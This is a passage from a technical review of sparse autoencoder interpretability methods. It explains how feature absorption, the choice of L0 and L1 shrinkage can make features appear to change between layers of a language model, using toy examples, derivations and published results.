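These features always have the same strength, which is unrealistic. When Chanin and colleagues let the parent feature's strength vary a little, the parent latent sometimes still fired on inputs containing both features. It fired at 0.22 when the parent feature had strength 1, at 0.12 when it had strength 0.9, and not at all at 0.75. They call this partial absorption. The child latent adds a fixed mixture of the two features, and the parent latent makes up the difference when the parent feature is stronger than its share of that mixture. A weaker form of absorption also appeared when 5% of the child's occurrences came without the parent, so absorption doesn't require a strict hierarchy.

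This matters for on-off overlap measures. Balcells and colleagues use a 20% cutoff, which an activation of 0.22 would just pass and one of 0.12 would not. A ten percent drop in the parent's strength between two layers could therefore make the latent seem to lose all its joint cases.

Replacing the L1 penalty doesn't remove the incentive for absorption. Chanin and colleagues trained a BatchTopK SAE with $k=2$ on twelve features. The parent fires on 40% of inputs, the child on 60% of those, and the ten others on 15% of inputs each. That makes 2.14 active features per input on average, but the SAE can use an average of only two latents per input. If the child latent absorbs the parent, the average number of latents needed drops to 1.90, which is within that limit. The SAE learned absorption without any L1 term in its loss.

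*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) derives a more general condition for dictionaries trained with an L1 penalty. At an optimum, no latent can fire only when another is firing, unless the two point in exactly the same direction. Separate "labrador" and "dog" latents break this condition, because "labrador" fires only when "dog" does. Splitting and absorption both satisfy it by making the latents mutually exclusive. Splitting gives each breed its own latent and drops "dog", while absorption keeps a "dog" latent that fires only for dogs whose breed has no latent of its own.

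Dorrell tested the condition on an SAE trained at layer 8 of GPT-2 small and found no violations among about 14 million pairs of latents. When he applied the same SAE to other layers, the number of violating pairs grew with the distance from layer 8. The condition is necessary but not sufficient, and it assumes an ideal encoder. Still, the result suggests that a dictionary's exclusions fit the statistics of the layer it was trained on, and that a dictionary trained at another layer may learn different ones.

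### The toy features at two layers

Suppose the four-feature toy data describes the residual stream at both layer A and layer B, and the model changes nothing between them. Dictionary A has no absorption and dictionary B has full absorption, perhaps because B was trained with a stronger penalty.

The parent's decoder is $p$ in both dictionaries, so its cosine is 1. But its latent fires on 25% of inputs at A and on only 20% at B. All of B's firings fall within A's, so the overlap (Jaccard similarity) is $0.20/0.25 = 0.8$. The Pearson correlation is

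$$\frac{0.20 - 0.25\times 0.20}{\sqrt{0.25\times 0.75}\,\sqrt{0.20\times 0.80}} \approx 0.87.$$

The child latent fires on the same 5% of inputs at both layers, so its correlation across the layers is 1. But its decoder points along $g$ at A and along $p+g$ at B, a turn of 45 degrees.

| Latent | Decoder cosine | Overlap | Correlation | Verdict from weights | Verdict from activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
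| Parent | 1 | 0.8 | 0.87 | persisted | lost a fifth of its cases |
| Child | 0.707 | 1 | 1 | turned by 45 degrees | persisted |

Both methods show a false change, but in different features. With weights alone, the parent looks stable and the child appears to drift, whereas with activations alone, the child looks stable and the parent appears to have become more selective. As in the bird example, the child only just passes a cosine threshold of 0.7, and it would fail if the parent feature were slightly stronger.

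The matching rule can also make a stable direction look lost. The child latent at B has a cosine of 0.707 with both the child latent and the parent latent at A, so nearest-neighbour matching produces a tie. If the parent is 1.5 times as strong as the child, the cosine is 0.55 with the child at A and 0.83 with the parent, so the child at B is matched to the parent. It then looks as if the parent split in two and the original child disappeared. One-to-one assignment avoids this error because pairing parent with parent and child with child gives the highest total similarity.

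The parent latents can also fail to match when both layers have equal amounts of absorption. Suppose the parent has two children, each on 5% of inputs and never together. Dictionary A absorbs the parent into the first, and dictionary B absorbs it into the second. Each dictionary's parent latent fires on 20% of inputs, but the two fire together on only 15%. Their overlap is 0.6 and their correlation is 0.69, both lower than when only one dictionary had absorption. This seems like a realistic worry, since Chanin and colleagues found that the absorbed letters varied widely from one SAE to another.

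### How it looks in a real dictionary

The "short" example comes from a Gemma Scope SAE at layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B, with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59. Balagansky and colleagues use the same SAE for SAE Match. To find the direction for each first letter, Chanin and colleagues trained linear classifiers, called probes, on the model's activations. They read these activations at the last word of prompts that list words with their first letters.

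One latent in the SAE clearly aligns with the probe for S. As a classifier for words starting with S, it reaches an F1 score of 0.81. F1 combines precision (the share of its firings that are correct) and recall (the share of S words it fires on). On "short", it fails to fire, and a latent that fires on variants of that word takes its place.

The "short" latent has a cosine of only 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of the S latent's. But it fires about five times as strongly, so it adds roughly the same amount of the S direction to the reconstruction. Chanin and colleagues found that setting this latent to zero greatly reduced the model's preference for the correct letter, while zeroing any other latent had little effect. After they removed the probe direction from the latent's decoder, zeroing the latent also had little effect, so its first-letter information was in the small S component.

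This would barely change a decoder comparison. If the next layer's dictionary had the same "short" latent without the component along the probe, the cosine between the two latents would be $\sqrt{1-0.12^2}$, or 0.993, a turn of about 7 degrees. The turn in the toy example is 45 degrees because parent and child are equally strong there. A latent for a particular word has to reconstruct much more than the first letter, so the absorbed part makes up little of its direction. Most of the absorbing latents that Chanin and colleagues detected had a cosine between 0.05 and 0.15 with the probe, which would mean a turn of 3 to 9 degrees. These angles are rough because the probe is only an estimate of the model's own direction.

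So for first letters, absorption should mostly produce false changes in the parent's firing pattern. These changes can be large when the parent misses many words, though one missing word makes little difference. If child latents absorb a fraction $a$ of the parent's cases and the activations are otherwise equal, the co-activation score between the complete latent and the incomplete one is $\sqrt{1-a}$, which falls below 0.9 once $a$ exceeds 19%.

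Published absorption rates don't give $a$ directly, because they count each vocabulary item once, while a co-activation score averages over running text. Absorption on a word requires a latent specific to that word, and SAEs tend to learn latents for common features. The absorbed share of running text may therefore be higher than the absorbed share of the vocabulary.

### How accuracy and absorption vary between layers

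Chanin and colleagues repeated the first-letter test on the Gemma Scope residual-stream SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents, at all 26 layers. For each letter, they took the latent whose encoder direction was closest to the probe. No SAE matched the probes' accuracy. The average F1 score was highest at an L0 of roughly 25 to 50 in layers 0 to 12, and roughly 50 to 100 in layers 13 to 25.

Holding L0 fixed doesn't give equally good latents at every depth. An L0 of 40 is near the best value at layer 5 but below it at layer 20. In these SAEs, a low L0 went with high precision and low recall, so a letter latent at layer 20 would tend to miss more of its words. It would seem to have specialised compared with its counterpart at layer 5. Necessity would stay high while sufficiency dropped, as would also happen with a real specialisation in the model.

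Setting each layer to its own best L0 is better but doesn't fully solve the problem, because the best value also varied with the letter and the test. Rare letters such as Z did best at the lowest L0. When Chanin and colleagues switched off one letter's latent and switched on another's to change the model's answer, the edits in layers 0 to 9 worked best at an L0 of 75 to 150. The narrower SAEs did better in this test too.

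Chanin and colleagues found that absorption increased with SAE width and sparsity, but they saw no obvious trend across layers 0 to 17. This gives no reason to expect absorption to grow steadily with depth. However, their layer averages pool SAEs with different widths and L0s, and two individual SAEs can differ much more than the averages do.

They also found absorption in SAEs they trained on the first eight layers of Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. All of the L1 SAEs had the same L1 coefficient and amount of training data, yet L0 in the Llama SAEs ranged from 27 to 110. Using one coefficient for every layer can therefore make absorption differ between layers simply because L0 differs.

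*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) also reports more absorption in wider and sparser SAEs. But in ReLU SAEs with an L0 below about 50, the best latents for a letter fired on only 9–70% of its tokens, and no other latent had absorbed the rest. These SAEs had no latent that represented the letter. Low recall is therefore weak evidence of absorption unless one can show that another latent supplies the missing direction.

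### Measuring absorption at every layer

The original metric of Chanin and colleagues is deliberately strict. It works as follows:

1. Find the main latents for a letter. Start with the best single latent and add another only if it raises the F1 score by more than 0.03. This catches ordinary splits, such as separate latents for uppercase and lowercase L.
2. Collect the tokens that the probe classifies correctly but on which none of the main latents fires.
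3. For each of these tokens, estimate how much removing each active latent would reduce the model's preference for the correct letter.
4. Count the token as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine above 0.025 with the probe and its effect exceeds the runner-up's by at least 1.0.

The absorption rate is the number of absorbed tokens divided by the number of tokens the probe classifies correctly. It probably underestimates absorption because it misses cases where several latents absorb the feature together or where a main latent still fires weakly.

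The third step causes a more serious problem for comparisons between layers. Around layer 18 of Gemma 2 2B, attention moves the first letter from the word's own position to the position where the model writes its answer. After that, removing a latent at the word's position has almost no effect. The metric would therefore show absorption vanishing in the late layers even if it were just as common there. Chanin and colleagues used the metric only up to layer 17, and they expect absorption to continue in later layers.

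Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a benchmark that applies eight tests to more than 200 SAEs, replaced the removal step with a projection. Let $q$ be the probe direction for a letter, scaled to length one. Latent $i$ with activation $a_i$ contributes $a_i\,d_i\cdot q$ to the reconstruction along $q$. If the main latents contribute less than the activation vector itself contains, the token's score is

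$$\frac{\sum_{\text{absorbing}} a_i\, d_i\cdot q}{\sum_{\text{absorbing}} a_i\, d_i\cdot q + \sum_{\text{main}} a_i\, d_i\cdot q}.$$

Otherwise the score is 0. The final score is the average over all tokens that the probe classifies correctly.

In the toy example, the formula gives $\delta$ on inputs with both features and 0 on inputs with only the parent. Under full absorption ($\delta = 1$), the average over the parent's inputs is 0.2, because a fifth of them also contain the child. At $\delta = 0.5$ the average is 0.1, while the older metric gives 0 because the parent latent still fires.

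The new score works at any layer where a probe can find the letter, and it doesn't require the model to perform a task, but it no longer shows whether the model uses the direction. Its definition of an absorbing latent is also fairly loose. In the benchmark's settings, any latent outside the main set counts if its contribution along $q$ is positive, however small. If the main latents fall short by 10% and fifty unrelated latents each overlap slightly with $q$, those overlaps all count as absorption. A higher score at one layer may therefore partly reflect a higher L0 or more overlap between directions there. Karvonen and colleagues report results for only one middle layer of each model they trained SAEs on, so they don't provide a profile across layers, although their benchmark could be used to produce one.

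The choice between strict and partial scores can reverse a ranking. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili, 2025) compares SAEs at layer 12 of a version of Gemma 2 2B with half the weights in its attention and feed-forward blocks removed. An SAE trained on the original model had an average absorption fraction of 0.106 and a full-absorption score of 0.102, while one trained on the reduced model scored 0.355 and 0.001. If higher scores mean more absorption, as the paper's appendix has it, the first SAE has less absorption by the partial score and far more by the strict one. A figure caption treats high scores as good, but the order reverses on either reading. If these SAEs came from two different layers, an on-off overlap measure would mainly detect the missing activations in the first, while a correlation would also be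 sensitive to the weakened activations in the second.

Scores from different papers are also hard to combine because the papers exclude different letters. *Tree SAE* (2026) counts a latent as representing a letter only if its F1 score exceeds 0.4. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) instead drops letters whose probe has an F1 of 0.6 or less. It also extends the test from first letters to families of concepts, which is useful because spelling is a rather special kind of hierarchy.

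In the toy example, the cosine between a latent's encoder and decoder directions is 0.71 for both latents affected by absorption and 1 for an unaffected one. Chanin and colleagues suggest using this asymmetry, which can be measured from the weights alone, to detect absorption, but warn that it may have other causes. Liu and Deng found an average cosine of around 0.8 in the Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2 9B, with a dip in the early layers, and much lower values throughout Llama Scope, a similar collection for Llama 3.1 8B. If absorption alone explained these values, it would be concentrated in Gemma's early layers and widespread in Llama. It's more likely that training choices and overlap between features also affect the asymmetry, so a difference between layers can't be attributed to absorption without a further test.

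### Designs that reduce absorption

The best-tested remedy is the Matryoshka SAE. Its loss sums the reconstruction errors of nested groups of latents, from a small group up to the full dictionary, with each group reconstructing the input on its own. The loss on the inner groups penalizes absorption. In the toy example, if the smallest group contains only the parent latent and that latent doesn't fire on $p+g$, the group's squared error there is 2 instead of 1, which raises the average error by 0.05.

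Karvonen and colleagues compared seven SAE designs at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, all trained on the same data in the same order. Matryoshka SAEs had the least absorption in the usual L0 range of about 40 to 200. Karvonen and colleagues put the advantage of hierarchical designs at 30–40% on their clearest metrics, which include absorption. As width grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, absorption worsened only slightly in the Matryoshka SAEs but more in every other design, with ReLU SAEs doing worst.

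Matryoshka did less well at reconstruction. At an L0 below 100, it came fifth of the seven in preserving the model's predictions, behind BatchTopK, TopK, JumpReLU and gated SAEs. Above an L0 of 200, it was often no better than the others even on the tests where it had led. The absorption results were also quite different in Pythia-160M, a much smaller model. Karvonen and colleagues attribute this difference to the smaller model's weaker representation of concepts such as spelling.

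A second drawback matters more for matching directions. The inner group is a narrow dictionary, so it is prone to hedging. If the parent latent alone had to minimise the reconstruction error in the toy example, its best direction would be about 13 degrees from $p$ towards $g$. The outer groups partly correct this, but a Matryoshka SAE may fix the parent's failures to fire while turning its decoder direction slightly.

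Tied weights address absorption more directly. If every latent must use the same direction for encoding and decoding, the parent latent can't have $p-g$ as its encoder and $p$ as its decoder, and a child latent along $p+g$ would also respond to inputs that contain only $p$. In toy experiments, SAEs with tied weights recovered both parent and child, even with ten features in nine dimensions, though reconstruction was then imperfect. It is uncertain whether this carries over to language models, where a separate encoder helps filter out interference from many overlapping features. Tied weights also don't prevent hedging, since the one-latent example in the previous section used a single direction for encoding and decoding.

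Another option is an orthogonality penalty, which raises the training loss when decoder directions in the same dictionary have a high cosine. Full absorption in the toy example raises the cosine between parent and child from 0 to 0.71, so the penalty would discourage it. But the "short" latent has a cosine of only 0.12 with the probe. A penalty strong enough to remove such a small component would probably also push apart latents whose features really overlap in the model. If real overlap differs between layers, the penalty would distort some dictionaries more than others.

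Researchers should use the same SAE design at every layer they compare. A ReLU SAE at layer 5 and a Matryoshka SAE at layer 12 would differ in absorption even if the features were identical. Using one design removes that difference, but even if absorption rates are low at both layers, the missing words may not be the same.

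## How does the number of active latents change the directions learned?

Two SAEs with the same width, design and training data can learn different directions if fewer latents fire per token in one than in the other. Researchers have usually treated L0, the average number of latents that fire per token, as a free choice between simpler descriptions (lower L0) and better reconstruction (higher L0). *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) argues that L0 has a correct value, the average number of features that are really active, and that an SAE with an L0 well above or below it learns the wrong directions.

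### Too few active latents

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's smallest toy model has five perpendicular features in 20 dimensions. Each feature is active on 40% of inputs, so the true L0 is 2. One feature, $f_0$, has a correlation of 0.4 with each of the other four, which are uncorrelated with each other. They trained BatchTopK SAEs on this data because these let them set L0 directly, including to non-integer values.

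At an L0 of 2, the SAE recovered all five features. At 1.8, the latents for the four features other than $f_0$ each took on a positive component of $f_0$, but no component of one another. Training moved this SAE away from the correct solution, where it had started. When the correlation was $-0.4$ instead, the components of $f_0$ became negative, and with no correlation there was no mixing. The mixing grew steadily as L0 fell from 2.0 to 1.7. Below 1.7, the latents hardly resembled the features.

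The negative components are a particular problem because most topics in text rarely occur together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a latent for French poetry that contains a negative amount of "Harry Potter". A decoder comparison would show this as a change in the latent's direction, even though the two subjects are unrelated.

A larger toy model has 50 features in 100 dimensions, with random correlations and a true L0 of 11. An SAE with an L0 of 11 learned the features exactly. With an L0 of 5, every latent was a mixture of features, and those for common features were affected most. But this SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, while a dictionary of the true directions, also limited to an L0 of 5, had an error of 4.88. Researchers often compare SAE designs by plotting error against L0. In this toy model, the mixed dictionary would look better than the correct one on such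 a plot wherever L0 is too low.

A smooth trade-off between sparsity and error is weak evidence that no correct L0 exists. The toy model has a correct decomposition, but mixing still lowers the error whenever L0 is too small. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reported a smooth trade-off, without a "knee" at any particular L0. It took this as some evidence that there is no single correct way to decompose the activations, but noted that this needed many more experiments.

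### Why reconstruction error rewards mixing

The cause is closely related to the hedging that Chanin and colleagues found in narrow SAEs. The difference is that here the other feature has a latent, but the limit on L0 often stops it from firing. The forum post *l0 is not a neutral hyperparameter* describes both problems as the same shortage of resources.

The first of two theorems in *Sparse but Wrong* covers the smallest case. There are two perpendicular features and two latents, but only one latent may fire on each input. Let the second latent point along $f_2$, and let the first point at an angle $\theta$ from $f_1$ towards $f_2$. If $f_1$ occurs alone with probability $P_1$, both occur with probability $P_{12}$, and all strengths are one, the expected squared error has the same form as in the one-latent hedging example:

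$$P_1 \sin^2\theta + P_{12}\,(1 - \sin 2\theta).$$

When $P_1 = P_{12} = 0.4$, a latent that points in the correct direction gives an error of 0.40, and turning it by about 34 degrees reduces the error to 0.154.

The theorem shows that the correct dictionary isn't the best one, but it doesn't identify which dictionary is. In this numerical example, $f_2$ never occurs alone, so one latent along $f_1$ and another along $f_1 + f_2$, the decoder directions of full absorption, would bring the error to zero. A low L0 can therefore lead to absorption as well as to less tidy mixtures of features.

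The second theorem extends the result to any number of features and any limit $k$. Suppose latent $i$ fires on some inputs where feature $j$ is also present but latent $j$ misses the cut. Now turn latent $i$ slightly towards feature $j$, by an amount $\varepsilon$. On those inputs, latent $i$ supplies a little of the missing feature, so the error falls in proportion to $\varepsilon$. On other inputs where latent $i$ fires, the turn adds error, but only in proportion to $\varepsilon^2$. At the correct dictionary, the slope of the expected error is therefore

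$$-2\,P(A)\;\mathbb{E}[m_i m_j \mid A],$$

where $A$ is the event that latent $j$ misses the cut in this way, and $m_i$ and $m_j$ are the strengths of the two features. The slope is negative, so a small enough turn always helps. The correct dictionary is not even a local minimum, which explains why the SAE that started there moved away.

The condition holds whenever some input has more than $k$ active features. For ordinary TopK SAEs, the theorem therefore predicts mixing even if $k$ equals the average number of active features, because some tokens will have more than the average. BatchTopK can give those tokens extra latents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not test TopK separately, but they expect their results to apply to it.

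The theorems don't explain the negative components in the toy experiments. They assume an SAE with tied weights and no constant terms, and under those assumptions the slope always favours a positive component, because both strengths are positive. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso attribute the negative components to negative correlation, but that explanation does not follow from the proof.

The constant term in the trained SAEs is a likely explanation. It can add the average missing amount of feature $j$ to every reconstruction. If $j$ is rarer than usual when latent $i$ fires, the constant adds too much of $j$, and a negative component in latent $i$ corrects the excess. If the two features are independent, the constant is right on average, so there is nothing to correct.

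### Too many active latents

An L0 that is too high also causes mixing, but less extensively. In the 50-feature model, the SAE with an L0 of 18 still learned many features correctly, whereas the one with an L0 of 5 had no clean latents. With enough active latents, the correct dictionary can reconstruct the input, so mixing features has little or no advantage, though the spare latents can still learn poor solutions.

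Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also changed L0 during training. In one run they lowered it from 20 to 11 over the first 25,000 steps, then held it at 11 for another 5,000, and the SAE learned the correct features. In another run they raised it from 2 to 11 on the same schedule, and many latents remained wrong. Two SAEs with the same final L0 can therefore differ because one had too few active latents earlier in training.

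### Estimating the right L0 in a language model

In a real model the true L0 is unknown, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use a proxy. The decoder pairwise cosine similarity, $c_{\text{dec}}$, is the average absolute cosine between all pairs of latents in one dictionary:

$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{1}{\binom{h}{2}} \sum_{i<j} |\cos(d_i, d_j)|,$$

where $h$ is the number of latents. If two otherwise perpendicular latents both mix in a feature $g$, with weights $\gamma_i$ and $\gamma_j$, their cosine rises from 0 to $\gamma_i\gamma_j$. Widespread mixing should therefore raise the average.

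In the 50-feature model, $c_{\text{dec}}$ was lowest at the true L0. This remained roughly true when the features were squeezed into 40 dimensions and so overlapped. With only 25 latents, $c_{\text{dec}}$ was lowest at an L0 of about 7.6, which is the average number of active features among the 25 most common. The best L0 is thus lower for a narrower dictionary. If this carries over to language models, a researcher who varies width at a fixed L0 also varies how far each SAE is from its best L0. This would apply to Leask and colleagues' GPT-2 experiment.

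To test the measure on real models, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents at many values of L0. They also used sparse probing, which tests how well classifiers that use only a few latents can perform labelling tasks, on more than 100 tasks.

- At layer 7 of Llama-3.2-1B, $c_{\text{dec}}$ had a clear minimum, much as in the toy model. The "elbow", below which it rose sharply, was near an L0 of 200.
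- At layer 5 of Gemma-2-2B, the elbow was also near 200, but above it the curve stayed almost flat over a wide range.
- At layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, the minimum was around 200 for BatchTopK and closer to 250–300 for JumpReLU.

Sparse probing worked best near the elbow in all three cases. This is fairly good evidence that very low L0s damage the latents, because the probing tasks use labels that play no part in $c_{\text{dec}}$, but it is weaker evidence for any exact L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso say that $c_{\text{dec}}$ is better at ruling out bad values than at finding the best one, because some curves have broad minima. It also tracks probing less well at high L0. They recommend using it alongside other tests where labels are available.

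Even a single layer may not have one right L0. At layer 12 of Gemma, an L0 of 750 seemed to make some latents cleaner and others more mixed. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that this L0 is too high for some latents and too low for others, since a BatchTopK SAE applies one threshold to all of them. This may be why JumpReLU SAEs, which have a separate threshold for each latent, did better at high L0.

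Most of the public SAEs they surveyed have an L0 below 100, well under their estimate of 200–250 for layer 12 of Gemma. But SAEs with an L0 below 100 did better on the first-letter test described in the previous section, so the best L0 also depends on which features one wants to recover.

Choosing L0 well doesn't guarantee clean directions either. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) generated more realistic test data from 16,384 features with correlations and hierarchies, in 768 dimensions, with an average of 34 features active at once. They trained SAEs of five designs, each with 4,096 latents, at L0s from 15 to 45, and none recovered the features perfectly. These SAEs were deliberately too narrow, so a better L0 could remove only part of the error. SAEs for language models are probably too narrow as well.

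### Why the same coefficient gives different L0s

With an L1 or JumpReLU SAE, the researcher sets the sparsity coefficient $\lambda$ instead of L0, and the resulting L0 depends on the data. The effect of $\lambda$ changes with the norm of the activation vectors, so the same value can penalize some layers more heavily than others.

Suppose the activations at layer B are exactly those at layer A multiplied by $s$. The same dictionary can reconstruct them if every latent activation is also $s$ times as large. The loss with an L1 penalty then becomes

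$$s^2\|h-\hat h\|_2^2 + \lambda s\sum_j z_j = s^2\left(\|h-\hat h\|_2^2 + \frac{\lambda}{s}\sum_j z_j\right).$$

Training at layer B with coefficient $\lambda$ is therefore the same as training at layer A with $\lambda/s$. If layer B's vectors are twice as long as layer A's, the penalty is effectively half as strong and more latents fire. A penalty on the number of active latents would weaken faster, to $\lambda/s^2$.

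*Browse these SAE Features on Neuronpedia* describes SAEs for GPT-2 small with about 25,000 latents at 12 points in the residual stream, all trained with the same L1 coefficient. L0 rose from 12 at layer 0 to 71 at layer 9, then fell to 54 and 59 at the last two layers. The post attributes the rise to the growing length of the residual stream vectors, which makes a fixed L1 penalty relatively weaker. A weaker penalty alone should have improved the reconstruction, but the share of variance explained fell from 99% at layer 0 to 92% at layer 9. The later activations therefore probably also became harder to describe with a few directions. However, the L0s don't show that layer 9 has six times as many active features as layer 0.

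Holding L0 fixed requires a different coefficient $\lambda$ at each layer. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024), ordinary SAEs had an L0 of 73.5 at layer 2 with $\lambda = 0.8$ and 69.4 at layer 6 with $\lambda = 4$. At layer 10, even $\lambda = 6$ gave an L0 of 162.7.

The SAEs at layers 2 and 6 had similar L0s but differed in reconstruction quality and effective width. Replacing the activations with the SAE's output raised the model's prediction loss by 0.016 at layer 2 and 0.144 at layer 6. The layer 2 SAE had about 41,000 latents in use, compared with 26,000 at layer 6.

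The relation between $\lambda$ and L0 also depends on the training method. With one recent JumpReLU method, a wide range of $\lambda$ values in the 50-feature toy model gave an L0 close to the true value of 11. If this also happened in language models, researchers could learn something about the number of active features from the L0 that training settles on. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso have so far shown this only in the toy model. For *SynthSAEBench*, they used a controller that adjusts $\lambda$ during training until L0 reaches a target.

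### What a constant L0 does to a comparison

Such a controller could give every layer the same L0. But if the true number of active features varies with depth, that L0 may be about right at one layer and much too low at another. The mixing then differs between layers even where the features are the same.

Suppose a feature $f$ keeps its direction from layer A to layer B. On average, 60 features are active at A and 150 at B, and both SAEs have an L0 of 60. Dictionary A has a clean latent along $f$. In dictionary B, the latent for $f$ also contains ten correlated features, all perpendicular to $f$ and to each other, with a weight of 0.2 each in a direction of length one. The cosine between the two latents is

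$$\sqrt{1 - 10 \times 0.2^2} \approx 0.77,$$

an apparent turn of 39 degrees. Each component is small, but together they can push a stable feature close to a typical matching threshold. With thirteen such neighbours instead of ten, the cosine falls below 0.7.

| Latent for $f$ at layer A | Latent for $f$ at layer B | Decoder cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | 1 |
| Clean | Mixed with ten features | 0.77 |
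| Mixed with ten features | Mixed with the same ten | 1 |
| Mixed with ten features | Mixed with ten others | 0.60 |

The case in the third row is probably common. The same text passes through both layers, so features that persist should keep similar correlations, and two SAEs that both have too few active latents may mix in the same neighbours. If a researcher corrected L0 only at layer A, the cosine would fall from 1 to 0.77 even though layer A's dictionary had improved.

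Having too few active latents also distorts firing patterns. If each latent at B still represented one feature, latents for at most 60 of the 150 active features could fire on an average token. A latent that missed 60% of its feature's occurrences at random would have a co-activation score of about 0.63 with the latent at A that fires on all of them. The real score would probably be higher, since the weakest activations are usually dropped first.

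The toy experiments show that an L0 below the true value causes mixing, and the theorems explain why. The sweeps on Gemma and Llama are consistent with the same effect in language models. The claim that a constant L0 produces false drift between layers is an inference, because it also requires the true number of active features to differ substantially with depth. The sweeps show little sign of such a difference, with the best L0 near 200 at layer 5 of Gemma and 200–250 at layer 12, but the flat curve at layer 5 could hide one. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also ran a sweep at layer 20, but thought that sweeping every layer would take too much compute.

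Other studies cover more layers but measure slightly different things. *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models* (Deng, Tao and Benton, 2023) decomposed the activations at all layers of four small BERT models, which are transformers that predict missing words. Activations were generally sparsest at the embedding layer, became less sparse with depth, and became sparser again near the end. If this holds for current models, using the same L0 at every layer would leave the largest shortfall of active latents in the middle layers.

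However, Deng and colleagues found direct counts of active features unreliable, so they instead divided the training loss by $\lambda$ and by the average strength of the strongest feature. With perfect reconstruction, one feature of strength 10 and ten features of strength 1 would score 2 on this measure, although eleven are active. On synthetic data the measure also levelled off above about 20, far below the L0s in the Gemma sweeps.

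*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) reports an "effective" number of features at every layer of Pythia-70M, another small language model. This number rises in the early layers, falls through the middle, and rises again before a final drop. It is the exponential of the entropy of the latents' shares of total activation, so it describes how evenly a layer uses its whole dictionary. A layer could use 10,000 latents evenly with only 20 active on any token, so a higher effective number does not imply that the layer needs a higher L0.

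The most direct evidence that the best L0 changes with depth is still the first-letter test, in which the best L0 was higher in the later layers of Gemma 2 2B. This result covers only spelling.

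## How does L1 shrinkage distort comparisons between layers?

Width, absorption and L0 affect which directions an SAE learns. An L1 penalty also affects how strongly its latents fire, even when their directions are right. The penalty grows with the sum of the activations, so training makes each one slightly too small. This shrinkage matters most for weak features, and a feature can keep the same strength from one layer to the next but become weaker relative to the rest of the residual stream.

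### The shortfall for one latent

Suppose a feature has size $x$ on some token, and a latent with a decoder direction of length one points exactly along it. If the latent's activation is $a$, the loss on that token is

$$(x-a)^2 + \lambda a.$$

The slope with respect to $a$ is $-2(x-a)+\lambda$, which is zero at $a = x - \lambda/2$. If $x$ is below $\lambda/2$, this value is negative, which ReLU doesn't allow, so the best activation is zero:

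$$a = \max\left(0,\; x - \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\right).$$

The L1 penalty lowers the latent's activation by $\lambda/2$ whatever the feature's size, so smaller features lose a larger share of their strength. With $\lambda/2 = 0.4$, a feature of size 4 keeps 90% of its strength, a feature of size 1 keeps 60%, and a feature of size 0.3 disappears. The feature's frequency makes no difference, because a token without the feature adds nothing to either term of the loss.

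In *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, Wright and Sharkey (2024) derive the same result for a feature that is either on or off. Their loss divides the squared error by the dimension $d$ of the activations, so the shortfall becomes $\lambda d/2$. They note that the Lasso, a form of linear regression with an L1 penalty, shrinks its coefficients in the same way.

The formula assumes that the latent doesn't overlap with other active latents. If two active latents have a cosine of 0.5, each falls short by only $\lambda/3$ at the optimum, because increasing either activation also reduces the error left by the other. So the shortfall can differ between layers just because their latents overlap by different amounts.

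To see whether shrinkage occurs in practice, Wright and Sharkey trained SAEs with 2,048 latents on all six layers of Pythia-70m, using the same L1 coefficient throughout. With their settings, the formula gives a shortfall of about 0.51 per active latent. On average, the reconstructions had 84–89% of the length of the original vectors at the first five layers and 99.5% at the last. These ratios also reflect features that the SAEs missed, so they don't measure shrinkage alone.

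The formula only partly predicts which latents shrink most. Wright and Sharkey retrained the decoders without the penalty and measured how much each latent's output grew. At layer 5, weak latents grew more, as the formula predicts, but so did frequent ones. The correlation between the growth factor and log frequency was 0.79, although frequency shouldn't matter under the formula.

### The same feature in a longer stream

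Residual stream activation vectors tend to get longer with depth. Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) confirmed this in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* by averaging the vectors' lengths at each layer over 10 million tokens. Growth of only 4.5% per layer would quadruple the length in about 32 layers.

Suppose a feature has size 2 at both layer A and layer B, while the norm of the stream grows from 10 to 40. A researcher scales the activations at both layers to a norm of 10, so that one penalty will suit both, and trains with $\lambda/2 = 0.4$. The feature still has size 2 at layer A but now has size 0.5 at layer B. Shrinkage by $\lambda/2$ reduces the latents' activations to 1.6 and 0.1. In the original units, these are 1.6 and 0.4, so an unchanged feature seems to have become four times weaker. If $\lambda/2$ were 0.5 or more, the latent at B would never fire, and the feature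 would seem to have vanished.

The feature did become less important, since its share of the stream's length fell from 20% to 5%. But shrinkage makes this fourfold drop look sixteenfold, because the estimated share falls from 16% to 1%.

Whether scaling helps depends on how the feature changes. The table gives the estimates in original units for the feature above and for one that grows with the stream.

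| Scaling and penalty | True size 2, then 2 | True size 2, then 8 |
|---|---|---|
| No scaling, same $\lambda$ | 1.6, then 1.6 | 1.6, then 7.6 |
| Each layer scaled to norm 10, same $\lambda$ | 1.6, then 0.4 | 1.6, then 6.4 |
| Each layer scaled to norm 10, $\lambda$ at B divided by four | 1.6, then 1.6 | 1.6, then 7.6 |

No choice in the table gets both features right. Leaving the activations unscaled preserves the constant feature but makes the other appear to grow 4.75 times instead of 4. Dividing both layers by the same number also treats the layers alike. Scaling each layer separately gives the growing feature the correct ratio but the constant feature a badly wrong one, unless the researcher also adjusts $\lambda$. That adjustment is equivalent to not scaling at all, so one penalty again gives different L0s at different layers, as in the previous section.

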